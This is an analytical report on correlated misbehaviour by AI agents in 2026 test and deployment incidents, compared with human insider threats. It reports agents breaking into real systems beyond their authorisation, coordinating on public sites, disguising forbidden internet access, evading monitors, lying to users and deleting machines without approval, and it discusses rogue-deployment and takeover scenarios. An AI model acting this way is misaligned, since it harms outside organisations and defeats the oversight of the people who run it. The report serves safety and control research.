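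One agent also left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It added instructions for using the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public. Using models from different developers may therefore do little to isolate agents from each other if they can all read the same website.

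iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that four Mythos 5 runs independently used the same kind of service to expose their attack tools to the internet. A faulty prompt led some agents to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution, which may have contributed to the misconduct. But AISI found that agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

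The nine Mythos 5 runs are not independent observations, because some runs used what others had left behind. AISI attributes most of the 19 unauthorised actions it catalogued to one sustained effort by one agent. Another 43 runs might include far fewer bad runs if no agent left anything for the others to find, or far more if one left something very useful.

AISI's security staff discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when general network monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped all the runs within an hour.

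### Separate instances with the same mistake

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. In September, the company disclosed a fourth incident. The four incidents involved seven runs, and Anthropic found that each was the work of a single instance that did not try to contact others. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

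In four of the seven runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attempted the same exercise, and each time it attacked the same real company, which had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. The four instances failed in the same way without communicating, so a monitor looking for messages between them would have found nothing. If Anthropic had run the exercise 400 times, the company might have faced hundreds of attacks. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that many deployed agents also share an environment, such as a company's main code repository, and that something in it could make them all misbehave at once.

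It is debatable whether Opus 4.7 was misaligned or mistaken. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic reran parts of the task with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. Mythos 5 looks worse because, although it kept saying that it was in a simulation, it continued to attack when Anthropic made the signs of a real system clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An unreleased research model stopped of its own accord when it realised its target was real. But when Anthropic reran it from various points in the record, it usually carried on, so its good behaviour may have been luck.

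Anthropic began looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed its own in July. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million matches. It found no other case as serious.

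### Rates with very different denominators

Those searches give rough rates of bad runs. Seven in 481 million transcripts is about one in 69 million. The first search, which covered only transcripts in which Anthropic thought Claude could have had internet access, found six in 141,000, or about one in 23,500. That rate is nearly 3,000 times as high. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

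Most of the difference comes from how often the model had an opportunity to attack, as it did with the low and high rates for the Hugging Face attack. In a huge number of the 481 million transcripts, the model had no outside system to attack, whereas every simulated run included one.

OpenAI has published misbehaviour rates for tasks closer to everyday work. Before releasing GPT-5.6, it tested how the model would handle real coding tasks taken from its own employees. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives the highest rate on OpenAI's chart as 0.00251, or about 25 tasks in 10,000. The misbehaviour included getting around restrictions and sometimes lying to users, and it was far more common in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5.

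According to the security company NeuralTrust, level 3 on OpenAI's severity scale for misbehaviour covers actions that a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting stored data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. In one example, a user authorised Sol to delete three remote machines. When Sol could not find them, it picked three others without asking and shut down work in progress on them, which was serious for the user but far from catastrophic.

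Suppose a company gives its agents 10,000 coding tasks a day and the rate of 0.00251 holds. The expected number of bad tasks is

10,000 × 0.00251 ≈ 25 a day

At a million tasks a day, the average would be about 2,500 failures. Neither average shows whether tasks tend to fail together, since dependence between failures doesn't change the average. If 10,000 tasks a day fail independently, the daily count will usually be between 15 and 35 and will practically never reach 100. But the average would also be 25 if all 10,000 tasks failed together on one day in 400 and none failed on the other days.

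To distinguish these cases, OpenAI would have to publish how the bad tasks were spread across days, projects and shared files. Even then, the agents on the German wiki might each have looked harmless if their tasks had been tested one at a time.

### Fewer flags and weaker monitors

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the rate of 0.00251 applied to Sol and covered the same kinds of behaviour, about 136 tasks would have been flagged for Sol and 68 for Astra, though the categories may differ. A falling rate is also hard to interpret if models are becoming harder to monitor.

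OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks when instructed to do so. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed. However, the evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests in which Astra was instructed to evade monitors, and Astra also did better in other alignment tests, so a real improvement seems likely, though its size is uncertain.

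A model can mislead a monitor unintentionally. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read models' reasoning, on records of its own incidents. They missed the Mythos 5 case because the model had argued so persistently that its environment was simulated, and they accepted the claim.

Other disclosures describe misbehaviour without giving a rate. In a statement quoted on the blog thezvi, OpenAI said that it paused an internal model after seeing unwanted behaviour during limited, monitored use. In one session, the model spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions so that it could post results publicly, although it had instructions to post them only inside the company. The statement doesn't give the number of sessions OpenAI monitored, so it can't be used to estimate how often such behaviour occurs.

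Better figures may follow as developers monitor more of their agents' activity. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use in customer deployments. Anthropic has extended its monitoring to most internal use of its agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Before July, it generally reviewed its evaluations only by sampling transcripts afterwards.

### Missing cases and unusual conditions

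The number of known incidents is a minimum, and some incidents stay hidden for a long time. The January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 went unnoticed for about seven months. During that time, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. The break-in happened in a test, so it does not contradict what METR said about public use, but METR's reviewers did not know about the worst incident in the model's record when they assessed it.

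Gaps in monitoring can also keep incidents out of the record. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that turned off both the blocking and the recording of dangerous requests. The risk in that case was misuse by people, but a similar fault could hide misbehaviour by agents. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic has also reported a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

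The way people find incidents probably skews the recorded mix of joint and separate failures. Outsiders found the wiki agents because agents that communicate on public sites leave messages behind. The lone Claude instances left little for outsiders to recognise, and Anthropic found them only by searching its own transcripts. Joint action on the open web may therefore be overrepresented among known cases. Agents that communicate inside a company's systems would be as hard for outsiders to find as lone ones.

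Companies also decide what to report. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and disclosed it, but saw the wiki activity as another example of misalignment it had already documented. OpenAI has since said that it needs to expand its disclosure practices. According to CTech, it also said that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment.

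Entries in a public database are an unreliable count of incidents, because one case can appear several times with different dates. The OECD's incident monitor has at least three entries for the German wiki case. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates it to May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines it with the Hugging Face attack. AI wrote the summaries, and plotting them by year would show a false trend.

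Even a complete list of incidents would not give a rate without the number of runs that went well. The wiki shows how many messages agents posted, but not how many other agents finished similar tasks alone.

Test conditions probably exaggerate some of the danger. AISI and Anthropic were running hacking exercises without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked its three main incidents. AISI says there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. The wiki and RubyGems cases are harder to dismiss because those agents were doing an ordinary task, looking up public information, and thousands of them broke the rules to do it faster.

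## What human insider threats show

Most known AI incidents date from 2026, but organisations have always had to trust employees they could not fully check. Security specialists define an insider as a person who abuses that trust. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) points out that this definition also works for an AI system if "entity" replaces "person".

Nobody knows what share of employees are insiders. *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026), from Google DeepMind, puts it below 0.1%, but says the share could be close to 100% among the AI agents a company uses internally. Martin and Mercer warn that organisations tend to underestimate insider activity, because capable insiders hide it and managers take a lack of evidence to mean that there are no insiders.

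Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan called insider threats in national security organisations "low-probability, high-consequence events" (Stanford News Service, 2017). *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects such events from nuclear sites, intelligence agencies, banks and bodyguard units. Insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In one database of crimes at other guarded sites, guards committed 41% of the insider thefts.

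### Robert Hanssen

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who worked on Soviet counterintelligence, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. According to the Justice Department Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), his spying contributed to the execution of at least three American sources and did hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of damage to intelligence programmes. He gave away some of the most damaging secrets, including the names of the FBI's most important Soviet sources, within two months of approaching the KGB in 1985, so catching him within a year of that approach would not have prevented those disclosures.

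The inspector general's office rejected the idea that Hanssen was a master spy. In 25 years, the FBI reinvestigated his background once and never gave him a lie-detector test. He repeatedly searched the FBI's computer system for his own name to see whether he was under suspicion. The system could record such searches, but nobody reviewed the records unless there was already an allegation. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it left its monitors off during the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

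The FBI also ignored direct warnings. In 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, another FBI agent, told a supervisor about unexplained cash in Hanssen's home, and the supervisor dismissed it. Years later, technicians found that Hanssen had tried to install password-breaking software. He said he needed it to connect a printer, and the FBI took no action.

A second spy made the case harder to solve. Aldrich Ames of the CIA had betrayed two of the same sources four months before Hanssen did. The FBI caught Ames in 1994, but Hanssen remained free and started spying again in 1999. By then, the FBI was looking for another spy, and its main suspect was an innocent CIA officer.

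### Fraud by one person and by several

Fraud provides many more cases than espionage. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly surveys its members about frauds that people committed against their own employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

| Offenders | Share of cases | Median loss | Mean loss (extremes capped) |
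| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $696,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $1,490,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $2,798,000 |

The median loss from fraud with two offenders is more than twice the loss with one, and with three or more it is almost six times the loss with one. ACFE suggests that this is partly because offenders who work together can get around more controls. But the figures don't prove that adding a partner makes a fraud bigger, since a large fraud may need more people. Losses also rise with rank, with owners and executives causing a median loss of $475,000, more than nine times the figure for ordinary employees. ACFE does not separate the effect of rank from the effect of collusion.

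About half of the accomplices were other employees, and most of the rest were suppliers or customers. Including these outsiders may help explain why collusion is much more common here than in a database cited by Bunn and Sagan, in which conspiracies of insiders made up about 10% of crimes. Both figures cover only discovered crimes. Groups may be better at hiding a crime, but they have more members who might talk.

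Even 10% is far more than chance would produce if disloyal employees were rare and never sought each other out. People recruit partners, so one employee's disloyalty makes another's more likely. Security planners often overlook this risk. Bunn and Sagan cite a survey of nuclear security experts in which most called a lone insider a highly credible threat and none said the same of a group. Yet in 1998 a group of insiders at a Russian nuclear weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb.

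### What each security measure reduces

Vetting is meant to lower the disloyal fraction by keeping risky people out. ASIS International's *Fraud Prevention Background Checks* (2026) reports ACFE's finding that 88% of fraudsters had passed their pre-employment checks without a red flag. This shows that employers can't rely on vetting alone, though vetting may still be useful, because the sample excludes the applicants it kept out. Martin and Mercer say that most known insiders turned after they joined, when a check at hiring could no longer catch them.

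Employers therefore also monitor the people they have hired, which can limit how long a disloyal employee can do harm. The typical fraud in ACFE's sample lasted 12 months. Warning signs are often visible earlier. In a study of computer sabotage that Bunn and Sagan cite, 97% of the saboteurs had already worried colleagues or supervisors, and their employers had ignored the signs. But that figure doesn't show how many harmless employees also worry their colleagues, so acting on every sign could mean investigating many innocent people.

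Least privilege means giving each person only the access the job requires. It limits the harm one person can do, even if the employer has no idea who is disloyal. *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall, 2005) recommends it along with separation of duties, logging and extra caution with system administrators. The FBI did not apply least privilege to Hanssen, whose computer gave him access to thousands of classified documents he had no need to see. Employers also have to keep access up to date, because of what Martin and Mercer describe as "privilege creep", in which employees change jobs and keep their old access because nobody cancels it.

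Separation of duties and the two-person rule both force a wrongdoer to find a partner. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with something that one person could use to cause a catastrophe. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) notes that this rule is routine in handling nuclear weapons and that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule.

Sagan argued that adding guards can make a site less secure, partly because any new guard might be an insider. If each guard independently has a 1% chance of being disloyal, a force of five has about a 5% chance of including at least one disloyal guard, and a force of 20 has about an 18% chance. Bunn accepted this but replied that a larger force has enough people to post guards in pairs and loses less if one guard changes sides during an attack.

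### The arithmetic of the two-person rule

Suppose 1% of employees are disloyal and an organisation pairs them at random. If their disloyalty is independent, the chance that both members of a pair are disloyal is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. Now replace the pair with two copies of an AI model that always fail together, each with the same 1% chance of being misaligned. Both are misaligned 1 time in 100, exactly as often as one copy would be alone.

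For a correlation r between the two, the chance is

p² + r × p(1 − p)

If each of two reviewers has a 1% chance of being an insider threat, and the correlation between them is 0.1, the chance that both are threats is about 1 in 900. Adding the second reviewer then cuts the risk about ninefold, compared with a hundredfold if the two were independent, so even a modest correlation removes most of the benefit.

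The calculation also assumes that the wrongdoer can't choose their reviewer. If a disloyal engineer can quietly take a rejected request to another reviewer, and 1% of reviewers are disloyal, ten attempts give an almost 10% chance of reaching one who will approve it. Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* recommends making it hard for employees to pick who reviews their work. Recording every rejection would also help.

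Human pairs can also fail from a common cause. At the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland in 2004, the vault opened only if two managers worked together. According to Bunn and Sagan, thieves kidnapped the families of two managers, forced the pair to help and took £26 million. (Prosecutors later accused one manager of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.) Better vetting would not have protected the bank from this kind of coercion, because loyal employees will also act to save their families.

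In October 1984, two Sikh bodyguards conspired to assassinate Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister. That June, her government had mounted an armed operation against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar. Officials had suggested moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter of her home, but she refused because she did not want to appear to discriminate. One of the killers was a long-serving guard and her personal favourite, and the other was new to the job, but the operation seems to have given both the same motive.

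Criminals had to reach two separate families to defeat the bank's rule, but an outsider might need only one message to subvert two copies of a model, if both copies read it.

### How instances differ from employees

The most important difference between human employees and AI instances is that copies of a model share dispositions. Redwood Research considers it very unlikely that even 10% of a company's employees are spies, so a randomly chosen colleague who reviews a spy's work is probably loyal. But a model that schemes in one context may well scheme in others, so its instances can't be trusted to check one another. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors do the checking. The experiments on shared errors indicate that this would help, though less than if the models failed independently.

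Instances also work faster and in far greater numbers than employees. They take so many actions that a few harmful ones are easy to miss, and they can divide the harm into many small steps. A slow response therefore allows more harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went from finding a way in to running commands on its servers and copying private data in under three days.

Human colleagues are also a much better source of warnings than AI instances are. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds in ACFE's sample, and more than half of the tips came from employees, so employees exposed nearly a quarter of the frauds. None of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board in July alerted a human. An employer who replaces a team of people with copies of a model may lose this source of warnings without noticing.

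Punishment may not work on instances either. The inspector general's office found that the FBI had "essentially no deterrence" against espionage and that this contributed to Hanssen's willingness to spy. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, argues that penalties can work on agents that feel no fear or pain, provided the agents are goal-oriented, meaning that their behaviour tends to bring about particular outcomes. A penalty might then change what an agent does, but only if it got in the way of the agent's goal and the agent took it into account during the same run. The violent agent in the simulated town received dozens of penalties and carried on.

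Other differences favour the operator. Kelly (2025), a retired FBI agent, said in the talk *Control & Computer Security* that adversarial testing works well on computer systems but is legally and ethically difficult with people, who have constitutional rights and may claim entrapment. A company can offer an instance a chance to misbehave, erase its memory of the test and try thousands of variations, whereas an employee would soon become suspicious. However, models can also suspect they are being tested, so a clean record is weaker evidence when the tests are less realistic.

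A company can also log everything an instance reads and writes, whereas human spies, as Redwood Research points out, can meet, plan and contact a foreign government outside work. This advantage depends on the company controlling the instance's channels, which OpenAI failed to do in July. It also depends on someone reading the logs, and nobody at the FBI read the logs of Hanssen's searches.

Catching one misaligned instance could reveal much more than catching one spy. The arrest of Ames did not expose Hanssen, but a company that catches an instance can rerun it under different conditions, find out what provoked it and check whether other copies respond in the same way. Shared weights make the two-person rule nearly useless between copies, but they also make a discovery more valuable. The company can restrict every copy or switch them all off, whereas the FBI could not have suspended all its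 agents while it looked for a spy. Switching off a model becomes harder, though, as more of a company's work depends on it.

### Whether the comparison helps

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that the US government should treat models in sensitive roles as insider risks. They cite Anthropic's 2025 study, *Agentic Misalignment: How LLMs Could Be Insider Threats*, as evidence that models have blackmailed people in research settings. They summarise the official definitions of an insider as requiring authorised access and actions that can damage national security, whether intentionally or not. The definition therefore applies to a model even if nobody can determine what it intends.

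The US military already runs AI models on classified networks, which gives them insider access. But most insider-risk programmes define an insider as a person, so they may not cover models. Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to test models in the settings where they will work, monitor them continuously and limit what models can do if testing and monitoring fail. They acknowledge that misbehaviour in contrived tests doesn't mean a model will behave that way in deployment.

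They also call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. That is reasonable for a single instance with one employee's access, since it could leak or delete the same files as the employee. But it is wrong for a population, because thousands of instances could turn disloyal in the same minute, which would almost never happen with thousands of employees.

The comparison has already exposed gaps in one safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) checked the case, which concerns a company called RobotCorp, against the British government's guidance on human insiders. The case did not consider that an AI might influence employees to do harm or help them get better at it. It also left out the possibility of an AI giving a malicious outsider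 access to the company's systems, on the grounds that a separate safety case dealt with misuse. People who study insiders already look for such partnerships, since many insiders have outside help.

Critics worry that the comparison encourages people to see human motives in software. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) likens research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, because in both cases people readily attribute beliefs and desires to something that behaves a little like a person. It criticises many claims of scheming for relying on anecdotes and weak theory, but does not claim that scheming is impossible. Martin and Mercer, who favour the comparison, also warn against careless anthropomorphism. They discuss a model that traded on inside information although its prompt suggested that management disapproved. An employee would see that disapproval as a reason not to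 trade, but Martin and Mercer argue that the model may simply have failed to draw that conclusion.

A further objection is that investigators may not be able to work out what an AI agent wants. They often infer a human adversary's goals from money, ideology or past behaviour. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes an agent that was told to get its code accepted and tried to damage the reputation of the reviewer who had rejected it. The attack served the agent's task, but someone looking for a bribe or a political cause would not have predicted it. However, human motives can also be hard to read. Hanssen's colleagues saw him as a devout, anti-communist family man, and the inspector general's office concluded that greed, ideology and resentment did not fully explain his spying.

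These objections apply most to measures that depend on motive, such as checking for debts, watching for grievances and threatening punishment. They apply much less to limits on access, which would restrain a confused instance as well as a scheming one. Requiring a second approval doesn't depend on motive either, but it relies on the two approvers failing independently. That is usually a safe assumption for two bank managers, but not when the same model does both jobs.

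## How researchers and laboratories judge the risk

AI companies have to decide whether it is safe to run thousands of copies of a model when those copies may be unable to check one another. They have begun to publish their reasons, and outside researchers have published replies. These judgements are weaker evidence than experiments or incidents, because the companies have a commercial interest in continuing to run the models, most critics depend on what the companies disclose, and nobody can compare a rating such as "low" with a record of past catastrophes. But each judgement depends on a premise, and the experiments and incidents provide evidence about several of those premises.

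### Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) raised the company's risk rating for "misalignment in high-stakes settings" from "very low" to "low". The danger is that a model with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with systems or decisions, for instance by falsifying safety research, and so makes serious harm more likely later. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic changed the rating because it had become less certain how models behave in cybersecurity work.

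*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide to Anthropic's argument, explains how the company reached its rating. Anthropic separates the misalignment it knows about from severe kinds it may have missed. It divides the unknown kinds into pervasive misalignment, which appears across a wide range of inputs, and context-dependent misalignment. It considers how likely each kind is, how much harm it would do and whether safeguards would prevent that harm. The company expects little harm from the known misalignment and considers pervasive misalignment very unlikely.

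Anthropic's case is weaker for context-dependent misalignment, because testers have fewer chances to see behaviour that appears in only a few situations. The company relies partly on the argument that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and it thinks current models aren't capable enough to do so. It also concedes that some forms of this misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

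Most of this depends on the premise that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. If so, the company can treat a lack of evidence for hidden misalignment as evidence that there is little of it. One case in the same report counts against the premise. An agent running Mythos 5 was forbidden to use the internet, and a filter blocked its first attempt. It disguised its second attempt and described it in its reasoning log as a harmless connection test. Anthropic decoded the model's internal activity and established that the agent was looking for a way around the restriction. 凤凰网 reports that the company called this clearly unacceptable. The agent misled anyone who read only its log, but that takes far less capability than evading every safeguard for months.

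Anthropic's argument about safeguards is that a model trying to cause harm would probably have to try many times, many of those attempts would happen where monitors can see them, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would then prevent the harm. How well this works depends on whether the monitors' misses are independent. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), a summary of a pilot study by METR, gives a catch rate of over 80% in artificial scenarios. At 80%, three independent attempts would all go undetected once in 125 times. But if the monitor misses the other 20% because it doesn't recognise a particular disguise, a model could keep using that disguise without being caught, and copies of the model may well think of the same one.

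The four steps also work best when attempts come one at a time, so that catching an early one prevents the rest. If a shared trigger misaligns 1,000 instances at once, a monitor will almost certainly detect it, but many of the instances may finish their attempts before anyone responds. William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation finds Anthropic's view of present risk broadly reasonable, but thinks the company underestimates widespread correlated failures where they would matter most. He expects many of its arguments to fail as models become more capable, especially if developers train more of them in groups.

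Anthropic also lacked some information when it made the assessment. It had not yet reviewed the transcripts of Mythos 5's attacks during the British government's tests. The report also disclosed a fault, unnoticed for eleven months, in the filters against chemical and biological misuse, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Outside review has added only limited assurance. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They used only the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions. thezvi found Anthropic's report moderately reassuring, assuming Anthropic had not left out the worst.

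### OpenAI's layers of defence

OpenAI is more openly doubtful about its own models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Anthropic held at the time that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) argues that the company can contain the danger with several layers of defence: aligned models, isolation, filters that block dangerous actions, and monitoring with a response. A Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that the balance between these layers changes as a model moves towards release. During research, OpenAI says it cannot yet rely on alignment alone, so it depends mainly on isolation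 and monitoring. When staff start using a model in their ordinary work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and relies more on alignment from then on.

The argument requires that the layers don't all fail together. Suppose each of four layers fails to stop a dangerous action 10% of the time. If they fail independently, one dangerous action in 10,000 gets through. If 5% of each layer's failures come from a cause that defeats all four, about one in 200 gets through. Such causes are plausible. When Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that a real system was simulated, that belief led it to attack and also misled the monitors that later read its reasoning.

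Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) raises the related objection that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real goals. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI replied that the company knew this and had designed its training to minimise the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

If the other layers fail, OpenAI can still switch the agents off. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system connected to every job in which the company runs a model for research. It stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the system itself goes down. The system works through the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers don't each have to write a stop function, and one command can stop thousands of copies that may fail together. It doesn't cover agents that customers run, though OpenAI presumably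 has other ways to stop those, and it can't remove a program that an agent has already left on somebody else's server.

Deciding to stop a job can take much longer than stopping it. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. A month earlier, OpenAI had said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it expected teams to pause if they could not show within 30 minutes that an alert was false. 日本時事新聞 also reports that OpenAI has run 10,000 agents together on a mathematics problem. A group of that size would do 25,000 agent-hours of work in two and a half hours.

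OpenAI does not present any of this as proof of safety. It wants a structured safety case before any major reinforcement learning run, but in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* it calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

### Sudden turns and growing ambitions

Anderson thinks something in a shared code repository could misalign all the agents working there at once. They might then, for example, suddenly attempt a takeover or work together on sabotage that makes later models less safe. Many accounts of AI takeover involve a model that secretly holds one goal across every context and waits for a chance to act on it, but Anderson's scenario doesn't require such a goal. A safety case showing that models have no lasting hidden goal would therefore not rule it out.

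Some evidence supports the first half of this argument. One added sentence made Claude Opus 4.8 mislabel most of the transcripts it was given, and four instances of Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company without contacting one another. The second half is less certain, because a trigger can make many instances behave the same way without giving them a plan. Claude instances with conflicting tasks sabotaged one another, and the agents in the July attack needed a message board and several days. Anderson considers correlated failures less risky than coordinated scheming, but still underestimated by companies.

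He also expects swarms, or large groups of agents acting together, to develop larger aims than their members began with. His argument loosely follows a post by Oak Hu and Alex Mallen, who judged in August 2026 that swarms were starting to pose an indirect risk of takeover. Agents with ambitious aims are less likely to succeed alone, so they have more reason to recruit others. If agents sometimes pick up new aims, those with ambitious aims will therefore try to persuade others more often. Shutdowns then remove the groups easiest to find and leave the most persistent.

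Suppose 1% of agents have an ambitious aim and each contacts ten others, while the remaining 99% contact one each. The agents with the ambitious aim then make about 9% of all contacts. If all contacts are equally persuasive, the share of agents with that aim will grow. If contacts from those agents are only a tenth as persuasive as the rest, their advantage disappears.

Experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues on how goals spread suggest that openly ambitious goals are often less persuasive than harmless ones. Harmless causes spread in almost every model tested, whereas the goal of AI dominance over humans spread in only some. A misaligned agent could hide its aim to get help with a particular action, but the agents that helped would not necessarily adopt the larger goal. The July agents also kept to their modest aim of passing a test, and Anderson acknowledges that the case gives his theory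 only mixed support.

### A hidden group inside a company

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outsiders who investigated the July attack, thinks a group like the one that carried it out could eventually take over an AI company. No scale exists for the severity of such incidents, but her impression is that the attack was more than halfway from the cheating that developers had documented six months earlier to a full takeover. In late August, she wrote that within six months leading agents would probably be able to maintain a rogue deployment, which is a group of agents that keeps running inside a company without its knowledge or control.

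She describes how takeover could follow. The hidden group compromises the systems meant to find it, brings in newer and more capable models, and tries to align them with its own interests. Meanwhile, the company hands over more of its work to AI, until the group controls how the company develops new models. By then, governments and armed forces may depend on those models, which could give the group a way to gain physical power.

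Cotra assumes that agents will become more ambitious and more careful to hide from people. The July agents were mainly trying to fool an automatic scorer, and she thinks they could have hidden much better if they had been worried about human investigators. METR's pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), provides a baseline. According to URIBurner, it found that agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but not made them highly robust.

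Cotra's six-month estimate covers only the first stage, and a takeover needs every later stage to succeed too. If there were five later stages, each with an even chance, the chance of all five succeeding would be about 3%. But this calculation assumes that the stages are independent, and a group that had compromised a company's monitoring would find most of the later stages easier. The argument is weakest on why people would keep supplying computing power and handing over work throughout. OpenAI, for example, isolated its training from the internet after the July attack, and it paused training of its most capable models in September after a different incident, in which an agent reached an outside chatbot. Cotra would answer that people might not know there was anything to stop.

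### Newport's case against the alarm

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, argues that commentators have read far too much into the July attack. If a company lets an agent take thousands of unsupervised steps with powerful tools, he expects the result to drift from the original purpose. He thinks companies should stop running such experiments and regulators should hold them strictly liable for the damage. So he disagrees with Cotra mostly about what caused the attack and what it suggests about the future.

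He first explained the swarm as a routine use of subagents. On 1 September, he corrected this, acknowledging that OpenAI had launched many hundreds of separate agents. These agents were supposed to be isolated, so his most reassuring explanation no longer holds. But he also notes that OpenAI had reportedly tuned the model to cooperate, which might make the communication less surprising.

Newport's stronger point is that dramatic excerpts from the agents' written reasoning are poor evidence of intent. One agent, for example, wrote, "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." He cites research showing that models sometimes produce plausible reasoning unrelated to how they reached an answer, and that prompts mentioning AI can elicit the science-fiction stories they learned in training.

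A reader replied that treating the agents as having goals still helps predict what they do. For example, the agents would probably have skipped much of what they did if they had not expected the scorer to check how they found the answer. That prediction doesn't depend on the agents having feelings or reporting their reasoning accurately. Aimless drift is also a poor explanation for most of the agents on the board joining the attack within a day.

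Newport's doubts about written reasoning would also weaken the laboratories' position, because both companies rely on monitors that read it. If it is a poor guide to what a model will do, the companies have less reason to infer safety from it, just as outsiders have less reason to infer malice.

### Whether a well-behaved majority would stop a minority

If only one instance in 1,000 is misaligned, it seems natural to expect the other 999 to notice and stop it. The difficulty is that most of the 999 may never come near it. Let k be the number of aligned instances that see the misconduct, a the chance that each recognises it, and b the chance that one that recognises it reports it. Let c be the chance that whatever misled the first instance misleads the observers too. If the observers otherwise act independently, the chance of at least one report is

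(1 − c)(1 − (1 − ab)^k)

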